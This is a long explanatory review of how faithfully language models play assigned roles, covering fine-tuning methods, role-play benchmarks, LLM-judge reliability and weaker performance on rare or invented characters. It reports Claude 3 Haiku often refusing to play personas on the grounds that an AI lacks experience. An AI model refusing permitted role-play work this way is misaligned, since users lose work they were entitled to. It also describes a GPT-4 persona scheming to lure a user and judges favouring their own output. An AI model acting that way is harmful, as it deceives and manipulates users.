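# How faithfully language model agents play roles, and what fine-tuning on uncommon roles does

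## What does it mean for a language model agent to play a role?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and role-play means asking it to write or act as a particular person would. The request can be as short as "You are a mathematician" or run to several pages of biography. People use role-play to build video game characters, companions, practice patients and stand-ins for survey respondents. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) traces the field from fixed templates, through imitation of a character's way of speaking, to attempts to reproduce personality, memory and decisions. It also cites 2025 figures that put Character.AI, a companion service, at more than 25 million monthly users.

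A role is the person, job or figure that a language model has to act as. A persona is the text that describes the role to the model, and a profile is a long persona that lists background, traits, motives and abilities. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as using software tools or making choices in a simulated town, rather than only answering questions. Role-playing fidelity is how closely the model's words, knowledge, reasoning and actions match those of the role.

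### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, they adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model is called a base model. Given the words or word fragments so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this conditional probability distribution as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce text, the software draws one fragment from the distribution, appends it and repeats.

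Predicting text about people requires some model of them, even though nothing in this procedure refers to people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation has to reflect what David wants and what Linda does not know. The ability to play roles therefore begins as a by-product of prediction, and it may be weakest for people about whom little text exists.

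A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Instruction tuning uses example conversations in which an assistant does what the user asks. Safety training then makes the model helpful, honest and unwilling to assist with harm. The trained model has a default behaviour, which is the manner and values it shows when nobody has assigned it a role.

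Most of this later training uses three techniques, which researchers also use to train models for role-play. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the same prediction task, but with a small, chosen set of examples. The developer pairs each input with the answer that should follow, then adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. To train a model to play Socrates, a developer would collect conversations with Socrates's replies written out and train the model on those replies.

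Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weights and train a small set of new ones, called an adapter. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapter might contain two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to the frozen matrix. Training then updates about 65,000 numbers for that matrix instead of nearly 17 million. The adapter is a small file that an operator can attach or remove, so it is practical to have one for each character.

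Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same input, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common method, training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It also compares the model with a frozen copy of the starting model to limit how far it changes. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict people's ratings, then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

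### Assigning a role in a prompt, and training on it

A persona in a prompt changes the model's output probabilities without changing its weights. The effect lasts only while the persona is in the text the model is reading, and the model returns to its default behaviour when the operator deletes it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects remain even when the prompt contains no persona. This persistence makes fine-tuning attractive, but it also causes the side effects.

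*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to give a model a role. Prompting needs no training and suits new or highly personal roles, but a long profile uses up some of the limited text a model can process at once. The paper describes supervised fine-tuning as highly effective, but each new persona requires new data and more training. Continued pre-training on books and encyclopedias can add knowledge about a character, but the model may lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. These methods are easy to combine; for example, a developer can fine-tune a model on role-play in general and then prompt it with the profile of a new character.

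An agent's profile is usually in its prompt, where it affects what the agent retrieves from memory, how it plans and what it does. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2023) describes three ways of obtaining profiles. Researchers write them by hand, have a language model generate them from a few seed examples, or copy them from data about real people, such as the age, gender, ethnicity and home state of respondents to the American National Election Studies. Writing profiles by hand gives the most control but takes the most labour. Generating them takes little labour, but the results may differ from the population they are meant to represent.

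### Kinds of role, and what each demands

Chen and colleagues sort personas into demographic groups (in which they include occupations and personality types), established characters, and individuals whose profiles are built from their own data. A finer division is more useful for finding where portrayals fail, because playing a pharmacist, a seventy-year-old voter or a depressed patient places quite different demands on a model. The table gives one invented or familiar example of each kind.

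| Kind of role | Knowledge | Ignorance | Style | Motive | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job: a hospital pharmacist | Doses and drug interactions | How to perform the operation upstairs | Brief, exact | To prevent a dispensing error | Rings the ward before releasing a doubtful prescription |
| Demographic group: retired farmers answering an election survey | Local prices, local grievances | The detail of most bills in Congress | Plain, sometimes impatient | Differs from one farmer to the next | Some vote, some stay at home, some skip the question |
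| Historical character: Socrates | Athens, its poets and politicians | Everything after 399 BC | Questions in place of lectures | To expose false claims to wisdom | Declines to escape from prison |
| Particular individual: one subscriber to a film service | The films she has seen | The plots of those she has not | The wording of her own past reviews | An undemanding evening | Picks a comedy and abandons it halfway |
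| Psychological condition: a patient with depression | Her own symptoms and history | The diagnostic criteria | Short answers with things left out | Not to be a burden | Cancels the appointment |

The column for ignorance covers a problem that human actors seldom have. A language model has read far more than almost anyone it plays, so staying in character means leaving out much of that knowledge. Wang and colleagues point out that a simulation of how people choose films goes wrong if the plots are already in the knowledge stored in the model's weights during training (its parametric knowledge). A model playing Socrates fails in the same way if it can debug software, however well it argues.

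Socrates and the film subscriber are each one person to match, but the farmers are a group, so no single answer is the right one. A faithful portrayal of a group has to reproduce the spread of its members' answers, including the unusual ones. A model that gives the most typical answer a hundred times misrepresents the group, even though each reply looks reasonable. Roles also overlap. Chen and colleagues describe a Socrates who tutors one particular user and is at once an ancient Greek philosopher, a known character and a partner shaped by their conversations.

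### Whether the assistant is a role as well

If a base model can continue anybody's speech, then the polite assistant that users meet by default may be just another role. Shanahan and colleagues defend the strong form of this view, that a dialogue agent has no authentic voice underneath its roles and "it is role-play all the way down". They reason from a simple way of building a chat system. A hidden preamble describes a helpful AI and is followed by a sample exchange, and a base model then continues the script as that character probably would.

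Shanahan and colleagues then qualify their comparison to an actor, because an actor studies a part beforehand and a language model commits to nothing in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a user tells a model to think of an object and, after many questions, asks what it is. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. The model never settled on an object, and each reply only narrowed the set of candidates. Shanahan and colleagues treat a character the same way, as a distribution over possible people that narrows as the conversation continues, and they liken the model to a performer in improvised theatre.

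This matters for fidelity because if a simulated patient's profile omits her childhood, the model generates one only when somebody asks about it, and may generate a different one in the next session. Shanahan and colleagues mention that the game is easily fixed by letting the model record its object in a monologue that the user cannot see.

On the role-play view, words such as "wants" and "believes" can be applied to the character but not to the underlying model. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network contains explicit representations of characters. They also don't treat role-play as harmless, since a user deceived into sending real money by an agent playing a swindler still loses the money. The view leaves open what sort of thing a character is. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism, on which characters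 emerge within a conversation and may plausibly have minds, against the position that they are mere illusions. We can measure how faithfully an agent plays a role without settling that dispute.

Shanahan and colleagues confined their argument to base models and said it was unclear how fine-tuning affects it. Marks and colleagues extend the account to post-training, their term for all training after pre-training, which they treat as refining one character, the Assistant. But the Assistant seems to have a special status among the characters a model can play. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that a post-trained model's predictions are least uncertain when it continues its own text as the default Assistant, and somewhat more uncertain when it writes as a pirate or a scientist. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report that models told to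 act as lawyers or researchers typically adopted the role but still called themselves an AI.

Any performance by a modern chat model mixes the assigned persona with the model's default behaviour. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this mixture by comparing the character's choice at each decision in a simulated story with the choice the same model makes without the persona. When the two choices match, the model may be following its ordinary habits even if it sounds convincingly like the character.

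### The conjectures of 2023

Wang and colleagues list role-playing among the unsolved problems of language model agents. They grant that models simulate common roles well (their example is the film reviewer) and then, in a single paragraph, make several claims that need separating:

1. Models simulate poorly those roles that people seldom discuss on the web, and roles that have only recently come into existence.
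2. Models may not capture "human cognitive psychology characters" well, and as a result lack self-awareness in conversation.
3. Fine-tuning on data from real people, collected for uncommon roles or for these psychological characters, may improve the portrayal.
4. The fine-tuned model may then do worse at common roles.

They also suggest better prompts and agent designs, and add that the number of possible designs makes the best one hard to find.

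The claim about rare roles is presented without an experiment. It is a reasonable inference from how pre-training works, but it could be wrong in at least two ways. A model might assemble a rare role from common parts, as a novelist can write a lighthouse keeper without having met one. Or a role might be rare on the web but still easy to play because its few descriptions are good. A fair test has to compare rare and common roles using equally detailed personas.

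The vague phrase "psychology characters" can refer to personality traits, mental disorders, or the hidden feelings and plans behind what someone says. Evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same claims about social simulation in *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents*. Their examples are little-discussed occupations, such as crime, and the personality traits of people in different regions. They propose the same remedy but have a different concern about it, which is whether the fine-tuned model can still solve general problems. A model could still do arithmetic but no longer play a film reviewer, or the reverse, so the two abilities need to be measured separately.

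The survey alleges two weaknesses but cites a source only for the one about psychology. Wang and colleagues write that previous research has shown this weakness, and they cite *Reflective Linguistic Programming (RLP)* (Fischer, 2023), a short paper by the developer of a chatbot framework. Fischer models an utterance as U = h(S, B, Tₛ, T_b), where S is the speaker's mental state, B is the speaker's belief about the listener's mental state, and Tₛ and T_b are the states the speaker hopes to bring about in the speaker and the listener. Fischer conjectures that every utterance could have come from different pairs of S and B. If so, a transcript never determines the mental state and belief that produced it. Fischer concludes that a model trained on transcripts cannot maintain a consistent mind throughout a conversation.

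The premise is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Human listeners face the same ambiguity and manage with probable guesses, which a predictive model also produces. The premise does support the weaker claim from the game of twenty questions, that unstated facts about a character stay unsettled.

Fischer's evidence is a single demonstration with GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI. The prompt, based on the witch in *Hansel and Gretel*, was "You are an evil entity called Bogus that eats children". The model answered questions helpfully, pursued no plan and soon let the conversation end. Fischer then made it fill in a hidden form before each reply, with entries for how the last message felt, what the previous plan was, what to send and what to plan next. With the form, Bogus proposed a game, soothed the user's doubts and lured the user to a secluded place. Fischer presents the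 scheming as spontaneous. The deceit may have been, but the form required a plan at every turn, so the presence of plans shows little.

The paper has no scores, human raters or repeated runs, and its comparison covers one persona on one model. This doesn't support a general claim about how models portray human psychology, and the second conjecture should count as untested at the time Wang and colleagues made it.

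Fischer also rejects the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose and asserts that no amount of fine-tuning could solve the problem. But the supporting argument concerns only records of what people said out loud, so it does not apply to training data that include a character's private thoughts.

### Three possible causes of a poor portrayal

Safety training may have made the first Bogus dull by blunting its menace, or the ten-word persona may have left the model to supply everything that makes a villain interesting. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4's training text surely included child-eating witches. Fischer's demonstration cannot separate these explanations, and most reports that a model plays some role badly have the same ambiguity.

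The 2023 conjecture about rare roles assumes that models play them poorly because they lack knowledge. If so, the base model should fail as well as the chat model built from it. Supplying the facts through documents in the prompt or through fine-tuning should help, and errors should be more common on details that few web pages mention.

A model may also play a role badly because of suppression, meaning that it has the knowledge but instruction tuning or safety training makes it unlikely to use it. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility separately from their remarks on rare roles. They note that developers align most powerful models with one set of approved values, while a realistic simulation of society also needs people with bad values. If suppression is the cause, a base model or one with lighter safety training should do better than a more heavily trained counterpart, and adding facts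 to the prompt should make little difference. The failures should mostly involve conduct that a helpful assistant avoids, such as lying, selfishness or rudeness, and they should appear even for well-known villains.

An underspecified prompt can produce near-identical characters even when the model has no defect. "A woman of 45 with depression" describes millions of people, and a model that plays the most probable of them will produce much the same woman each time. Chen and colleagues say that demographic personas draw on statistical stereotypes, as one would expect from so little text. If the prompt is the cause, a longer profile should reduce the sameness. If detailed profiles still produce near-identical patients, there must be another cause.

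The three causes need different fixes, and fine-tuning on real human data is the obvious choice only for missing knowledge. The causes are also hard to separate because they tend to occur together. People-smugglers, for example, are rare in training text, behave in ways that safety training discourages, and are usually described in experiments by a one-line persona. A low score for that role could come from any or all of these causes, and experiments need to vary them one at a time to tell which.

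## How is role-playing fidelity measured, and can the scores be trusted?

Role-play tests measure different things. Some compare wording, some rate interview answers, some infer a personality, and some stage a scene and count the mistakes. Most rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, because human marking is slow. In *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), people rated seven models' versions of scenes from novels, taking about 15 minutes per scene.

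### Word overlap with reference answers

The simplest automatic method counts the words that a model's answer shares with a reference answer. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) used this method for RoleBench, a benchmark of 100 characters from film and television scripts. Its measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The score combines the fraction of the reference and the fraction of the answer that this sequence covers.

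Suppose a model playing Hannibal Lecter has to count the items in a list, and the reference answer is "Three, my dear". The answer "It is three, dear" shares two words with the reference. Those words make up two thirds of the reference and half of the answer, so the answer scores 0.57, the harmonic mean of the two fractions. The wrong answer "Nine, my dear" also shares two words with the reference but is shorter, so it scores 0.67.

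RoleBench reduces this problem by measuring how much a model's answers overlap with three sets of references: in-character answers for style, plain correct answers for accuracy, and answers about the character's life for knowledge of the role. But GPT-4 wrote the in-character references, and GPT-3.5 wrote the ones about the characters' lives. Annotators checked a sample and found that 77% correctly conveyed the role's style, personality and knowledge. A high style score therefore means that a model's answers resemble GPT-4's impression of Lecter. Unsurprisingly, GPT-4 itself scored highest on style for the English roles.

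### Interviews scored on rubrics

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses no reference texts. A language model reads the persona, picks suitable settings from a list of 150 (such as a wedding, a hiking trail or a conference) and writes questions for them. The questions cover five tasks: choosing an action, justifying an action, speaking in the right manner, staying consistent with the persona, and responding to provocation without toxic language. The model under test answers in role. For each question, a language model writes a sample answer for each mark from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3-70B then mark the real answer using the rubric and the samples, and the final score is the average of their marks.

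Samuel and colleagues tested ten models on 200 personas and 10,000 questions. Nine averaged between 3.98 and 4.51, while Claude 3 Haiku, which often refused on the grounds that an AI has no personal experience, averaged 3.64. GPT-4.1 tied with the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B at 4.49. Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are not necessarily better at playing personas. But the models could also tie if most competent answers earned a four or a five, which would leave little room on the scale for better ones.

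Rubric scoring also doesn't compare answers with those of a real person. *PersonaGym* can show that an answer suits a cowboy, but not that a particular cowboy would have given it. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that a system can maintain a persona's voice without predicting that person's decisions.

### Psychological questionnaires put to the character

An obvious test of role-playing fidelity is to have the character fill in a personality questionnaire, like those psychologists use with people. *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach as popular for chatbots and questions its validity. One worry is that a model told to be shy can give a shy person's answers on the questionnaire and then be talkative in conversation.

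*InCharacter* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the tick-box questionnaire with an interview. It puts each questionnaire item to the character as an open question, and a second model converts the answers into personality scores. It then compares the result with the personality that fans have voted for on a website called the Personality Database.

One common questionnaire measures the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In CoSER's test, GPT-4o matched the fans' view on 76.5% of individual traits but got a character's full set right only 32.6% of the time. Even a full match is weak evidence of fidelity, because very different people can share the same five scores, and a model that gets a character's temperament right can still describe events that never happened to the character.

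### Acted scenes with points deducted

The CoSER protocol tests a model by having it act out a whole scene based on a conversation from a novel. The model is given the setting and the characters' profiles and motives. It then plays every character, with each character's private thoughts hidden from the others. A second model chooses who speaks next, a third describes the surroundings, and the scene lasts at most 20 turns.

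An LLM judge, GPT-4o by default, compares the scene with the book's conversation, lists the lapses, such as a character lacking initiative or departing from the original, and rates each lapse's severity from 1 to 5. It does this separately for human-likeness, character fidelity, the quality of the storyline and its consistency with the book. Each score is 100 minus 5 times the total severity, plus 1.5 times the number of turns.

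The Moral RolePlay benchmark, in which models play characters ranging from heroes to villains, uses a similar formula on a five-point scale:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

Here D is the total severity of the lapses, Dₘ is the severity of the worst one, and T is the number of turns. Suppose a model commits two lapses, of severity 2 and 3, in four turns. Then D = 5, Dₘ = 3 and T = 4, so S = 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 2.8. Because of the Dₘ term, one severe lapse lowers the score more than several small ones with the same total severity. Five lapses of severity 1 in four turns would give 3.0, and a single lapse of severity 5 would give 2.6.

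The last term is a length bonus. Longer scenes contain more opportunities for error, so without a correction a model could improve its score by ending the scene early. Ignoring the small term for the worst lapse, the score stays level if the model accumulates 0.3 points of severity per turn. The break-even rate in CoSER is the same (1.5 divided by 5). A model that stays below this rate raises its score by talking for longer. Under the Moral RolePlay formula, a flawless scene scores 5.6 after four turns and 8 after twenty, unless the benchmark caps the score, so comparisons are safest between scenes of similar length. The correction seems to help on balance, since the judge's agreement with people fell from 68.6% to 64.5% when Wang and colleagues removed it from CoSER.

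Scoring each dimension separately also shows where models fail. These models could write a well-constructed scene with noticeably inaccurate characters. GPT-4o scored 80.3 for storyline quality but only 49.0 for character fidelity, and none of the other models scored higher on fidelity.

CoSER scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because researchers change the judge and the scene length. *Adversarial Closed-Loop Curriculum for Evolving Role-Playing Agents* (2026) uses 30-turn conversations, with GPT-4o as both the conversation partner and the judge. *ACTOR* (2026) uses the newer GPT-5.6-Luna for both, and states that it does not compare its absolute scores with the original CoSER scores.

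### How a famous name can inflate a score

Most of these tests use famous characters. CoSER draws on a readers' list of the best books ever, and RoleBench checked that GPT-4 already knew each character well. A name like Harry Potter lets a model use what it learned about him in training, including dialogue, plot summaries and fan discussions. The model can then do well even if it makes poor use of the profile in the prompt, but it will lose that advantage when it plays an unknown person. Comparing responses with the book adds to the problem, because a model that recites a remembered line receives credit for fidelity.

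Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tried to measure this advantage by replacing the name of the character being played with a placeholder throughout the prompt. They put the name back before scoring the model's answers. They used two benchmarks. CharacterEval has 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, and a model trained for the purpose scores the answers from 1 to 5. RoleAgentBench has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts, and an LLM judge compares two answers in both orders. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times.

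| Model | Character consistency with the name | Without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 |
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 |

Peng and Chen say that anonymising characters degrades performance, but on CharacterEval only GPT-4o's score fell significantly, by about 3%, while the other two models' scores barely changed. GPT-4o's largest drop was in how well the character's behaviour fitted the persona, from 2.839 to 2.607. On RoleAgentBench, answers produced with names won more often than those produced without them.

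Fame could still give a larger advantage than the study measured, because Peng and Chen hid only the name of the character being played. A profile of Harry Potter still mentioned his friends Ron and Hermione, and in one of their examples the unnamed Draco Malfoy talks about Potter, Longbottom and a magical object from the first book. A model that identifies the character from these clues can still use what it learned about him in training. The study therefore measures the effect of showing the model the name, which is probably smaller than the effect of having trained on the books.

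Peng and Chen then tested whether personality information could make up for the missing name. They added the character's Myers-Briggs type, which classifies people on four either-or scales such as introvert or extravert, and an explanation of the categories. The type came from a questionnaire that the model completed in character, from an interview, or from fans' votes. With types from the questionnaire, GPT-4o's character consistency rose from 2.801 to 2.975 on the characters for which votes existed. Gemini's rose slightly, from 3.254 to 3.282, and Llama's fell slightly, from 2.898 to 2.887.

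Personality types generated by models worked about as well as those chosen by fans' votes. A type inferred from a character's profile adds no new facts about the character, so it probably changes how the model uses the facts it already has. GPT-4o seems to have become more theatrical, since its score for varied expression rose from 2.020 to 2.938 while its scores for accurate knowledge and empathy fell slightly. Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter books also preferred the answers written with personality information, although their test covered only five characters.

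### The right character at the wrong time

A profile usually describes a character as if he never changed. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's answers fit the stage a character has reached in the story. Its pipeline uses a language model to trace how a character moves along a psychological scale over a novel and to divide that movement into phases. Harry Potter, for instance, goes from wanting wrongdoers punished in the first book to forgiving them in the fifth. The full dataset contains 570 of these arcs for 87 characters in 19 novels.

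The benchmark then puts the same situation to the character at every phase. In one of its 4,854 situations, a former bully gets in touch after ten years and asks for help. The early Harry should refuse, the middle one hesitate and the late one agree. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 100 on three questions: whether the action fits the phase, whether the reasoning fits it, and whether the reasoning that belongs to that phase would lead to that action. A further score compares the answers from all phases in sequence, to detect models that give much the same answer every time but still average well.

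Song and colleagues evaluated the models on five novels whose character arcs human annotators had checked. Given only the character's identity and the chapter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 52.4 overall. Adding passages and summaries from the book raised this to 57.7 at best, while adding a description of the character's arc up to that chapter raised it to 62.4. The arc description beat the best alternative by only 0.5 points on scenes taken from the book, but by 7.7 points on situations set outside the character's world, where the book has no answer to retrieve.

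In a follow-up test, two of the three models did nearly as well with a prompt that named just the psychological scale and the current phase as with the full description, which was about forty times as long. Those models apparently already had or could infer most of the missing information, so their earlier mistakes seem to have come more from an underspecified prompt than from a lack of knowledge.

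The size of these gains is less certain because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, the same pipeline produced both the arcs given to the models and the judge's reference answers. A model given the arc has therefore already seen the interpretation of the novel that the judge scores it against.

The sequence score also deserves some caution. When Song and colleagues scrambled the order of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers, its score fell by only 1.3 to 6.3 points, while the score of a model they had trained on arcs fell by 8.8 to 23.0. DeepSeek's answers from different phases may have been so similar that their order hardly mattered.

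### When LLM judges agree with people

LLM judges are fairly good at ranking models that differ a lot. In the RoleBench study, GPT-4 and human raters ranked five models and disagreed only about which came second and which third. Samuel and colleagues had five people score 1,500 PersonaGym answers with the same rubric the LLM judges used. The rank correlation between the human and automatic scores averaged 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

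The correlation behind that average varied widely between tasks. For LLaMA-2-70B it was 0.85 on choosing an action but only 0.40 on staying consistent with the persona. The judges were also poor at detecting when an answer didn't sound like the persona. When three models played a 22-year-old writer from London, the judges gave them 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0. People gave them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0, because only one answer used any British vernacular and none had the polish expected of a writer.

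A judge model may also favour its own kind of writing. On CoSER, GPT-4o gave its own scenes an average score of 60.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57.2. Human raters preferred Claude's, by 6.2 to 5.0 on a ten-point scale, and Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT-4o's preference for its own output. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before answering, agreed with people 77.5% of the time as a judge, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4o.

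BLEU, an older word-overlap measure, reached 75.3%, higher than GPT-4o. The comparison covered only seven models, and the team had trained the one people liked best on dialogue from novels, which also gives it an advantage in word overlap with novels. This is too little evidence to justify returning to word-overlap measures, but it does show that a sophisticated judge isn't always better than a crude measure.

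Human marks are also an imperfect standard. The two Harry Potter experts in Peng and Chen's study showed only fair to moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.31 on one task and 0.42 on the other (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The five people who used PersonaGym's detailed rubric reached 0.71, which suggests that precise criteria help people as well as models.

### When judges give everyone high marks

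Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* that fidelity should not be judged by a single overall score. Judges that give one tend to reward any reply that is fluent, helpful and plausible in context, even if the person being played would not have said it. The automatic scores for Eeyore, a model fine-tuned to play patients with depression, were also too uninformative to support many conclusions. Li and colleagues instead have the judge infer from the reply what the speaker is trying to do, how they relate to the listener, and how they use language.

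The PRISM method uses three descriptions for each aspect it scores. For a very agreeable persona, the descriptions of how it relates to the listener are warm and accommodating, flat or mixed, and blunt. PRISM takes the probability that the judging model assigns to each description and rescales the three probabilities to add up to one. The score for each aspect is the rescaled probability of the description that matches the persona, and the final score is the average over all three aspects. For example, aspect scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would give a final score of 0.6.

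In the hardest test, the judge had to score a fitting reply above two that nearly fit, such as a reply written for an extravert when the persona was agreeable. GPT-5.4, reasoning step by step and scoring from 1 to 5, succeeded in 46.6% of cases. PRISM, using Qwen2.5, an older open model, succeeded in 68.2%.

Much of that gap comes from ties, which counted as failures. A judge with only five possible scores produces many ties. Llama 3.1, scoring in the ordinary way, succeeded in 3.9% of cases, while random scores without ties would succeed in about 33%. If a tie counts as half a success in each pairwise comparison, GPT-5.4 reaches 79.1% and PRISM 80.9%.

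With Llama as the judge both times, PRISM raised the pairwise result from 58.3% to 75.9%. Structured inference seems to improve weak judges considerably, but it is unclear whether strong judges need it. The test also assumes that a reply written for one trait is wrong for another, although an extravert's reply can also be agreeable.

Other researchers have tried smaller fixes. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) scores each sentence separately, so that a long answer's average score doesn't hide a lapse. *PersonaArena* (2026) uses three judges and adds a fourth when they disagree too much. A panel can correct for one judge's bias, but it won't catch a bias that all the judges share, such as favoring politeness.

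### Whether a judge marks down a convincing villain

Safety training may make a model play villains too mildly, and most of the judges have had safety training too. A judge might therefore give a manipulative villain a low mark for being manipulative. This concern is reasonable because Li and colleagues found that judges overrate plausible replies, and they cite earlier work on a bias towards helpfulness. However, the agreement figures above don't separate villains from other characters, so they can't show whether judges do this or how much it matters.

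Some rubrics penalise models by design for playing villains faithfully. PersonaGym's toxicity task gives higher marks to inoffensive answers whatever the persona, and those marks count towards the overall score. Claude 3 Haiku, the model that most often refused to play its part, scored 4.94 out of 5 on this task. Chen and colleagues also expect a model playing a vicious character to avoid harmful content. Avoiding harm may be a sensible requirement for a commercial product, but it should be scored separately from fidelity.

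If LLM judges are biased against villains, the bias would matter most for Moral RolePlay, where models score lower on less moral characters. Comparison with the original text offers some protection, since a judge shown the villain lying in the book should be less likely to mark a lie as a role-playing error. A direct test would have readers who know the books rate portrayals of heroes and villains, then check whether the LLM judge's scores fall further below the readers' scores for villains than for heroes.

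### One person or a whole population

All of these instruments score one portrayal at a time, so they cannot measure the variety within a simulated group. Changes that raise individual scores can even reduce that variety.

Suppose that of 100 retired farmers, 60 vote for one party, 30 vote for another and 10 don't vote. A model that predicts every farmer will vote for the first party is right about 60 of them. A second model that assigns the three outcomes at random in the correct proportions is right about 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 on average. The first model has higher individual accuracy, even though its simulated farmers all vote the same way.

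A group-level test has to compare the real and simulated distributions. One simple measure adds up the differences between the real and simulated shares and halves the total. The first model is off by 40, 30 and 10 percentage points, which gives 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second scores 0, a perfect match. The second model still cannot predict how any particular farmer will vote, so researchers who need both kinds of fidelity have to report both scores. In clinical role-play, PSI-Bench examines variety among simulated psychiatric patients, which a judge cannot assess by reading one convincing transcript at a time.

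## Are models worse at roles that are rare in their training text?

A model playing a famous figure can fill gaps in the prompt with what it learned about that person in training, but if the figure is obscure or invented, it has to fill them with whatever is typical of similar people.

If a model is told only "You are Sherlock Holmes" and asked how it spends an evening without a case, it will probably mention the violin, chemistry or cocaine, because its training text often links them to Holmes. If the prompt is "You are Edda Marsh, a consulting detective in Hull in 1891", the model has no text about Marsh to draw on, so it has to produce something that suits a Victorian detective in general. Since so much writing about Victorian detectives is about Holmes, Marsh may well play the violin too. Adding to her prompt that she does a fish merchant's accounts in the evenings and cannot stand music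 solves the problem for this question, but the model still has to invent whatever the prompt leaves out, such as her schooling.

If this explanation is right, a role's rarity should hurt performance most when the persona description is short or the questions go beyond it, and only a little when the prompt already contains the information needed to play the role.

### Factual errors about minor characters

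Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, wrote 72,000 interview questions for about 2,000 characters from film scripts and plays. They split each answer into single claims about the story, called atomic facts, and measured factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Within a story, precision was lower for less popular characters.

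Some of the questions were traps, such as one asking Anakin Skywalker, from *Star Wars*, how his friendship with Spock, from *Star Trek*, affected his decisions. The baseline system, which had a profile and retrieved dialogue, answered as if the two were friends.

Sadeq and colleagues proposed RoleFact, a remedy that tests the model's stored knowledge more strictly than information from the script. The model drafts an answer from the profile and the retrieved script passages, then splits the draft into facts. The system keeps any fact that the passages support. For each remaining fact, it asks the model several times whether the story supports it, and keeps the fact only if at least 60% of the replies are yes. The model then rewrites the answer without the rejected facts.

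With GPT-3.5, RoleFact raised precision on the trap questions from 0.61 to 0.72, an 18% improvement. The improvement was 23% when Sadeq and colleagues left out the ten most popular characters in each story, so RoleFact helped more with obscure characters. They also removed each source of information in turn. Hiding the names in the prompts, which makes it harder for the model to use its stored knowledge, cut precision from 0.72 to 0.56. Removing the script passages cut it to 0.58, and removing the profile to 0.64.

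This is reasonable evidence that a model's factual accuracy falls as characters get more obscure, at least for the small and mid-sized models of 2024. It doesn't isolate the effect of rarity in the training text, because minor characters also have fewer lines in the script, which leaves the system less to retrieve. The interviews also test factual knowledge of the story, the part of a portrayal where stored knowledge should matter most.

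### Famous and invented characters in the same test

*FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared how models played ten established characters and ten invented ones in scenes with characters from books. Half of each group spoke English and half Chinese. A judge compared the tested model's reply with a baseline model's reply for the same character (the baseline for English was GPT-4.1). The tested model got 3 points for a clear win, 1 for a narrow win, 0.5 for a tie and none for a loss. Its final score was the percentage of the maximum points, so a model that tied every time would score 16.7.

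Every model scored higher on the established characters in both languages. The gap ranged from 0.04 points for Qwen3-8B to 19.02 points for DeepSeek-R1, both in English. It was usually larger for models that reason before answering.

| Model | English gap, no reasoning | English gap, reasoning | Chinese gap, no reasoning | Chinese gap, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 15.13 |
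| Qwen3-32B | 4.36 | 11.92 | 8.70 | 17.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.47 | 12.43 | 8.24 | 15.49 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.58 | 11.42 | 10.31 | 9.65 |
| DeepSeek (V3, then R1) | 5.92 | 19.02 | 15.90 | 8.31 |

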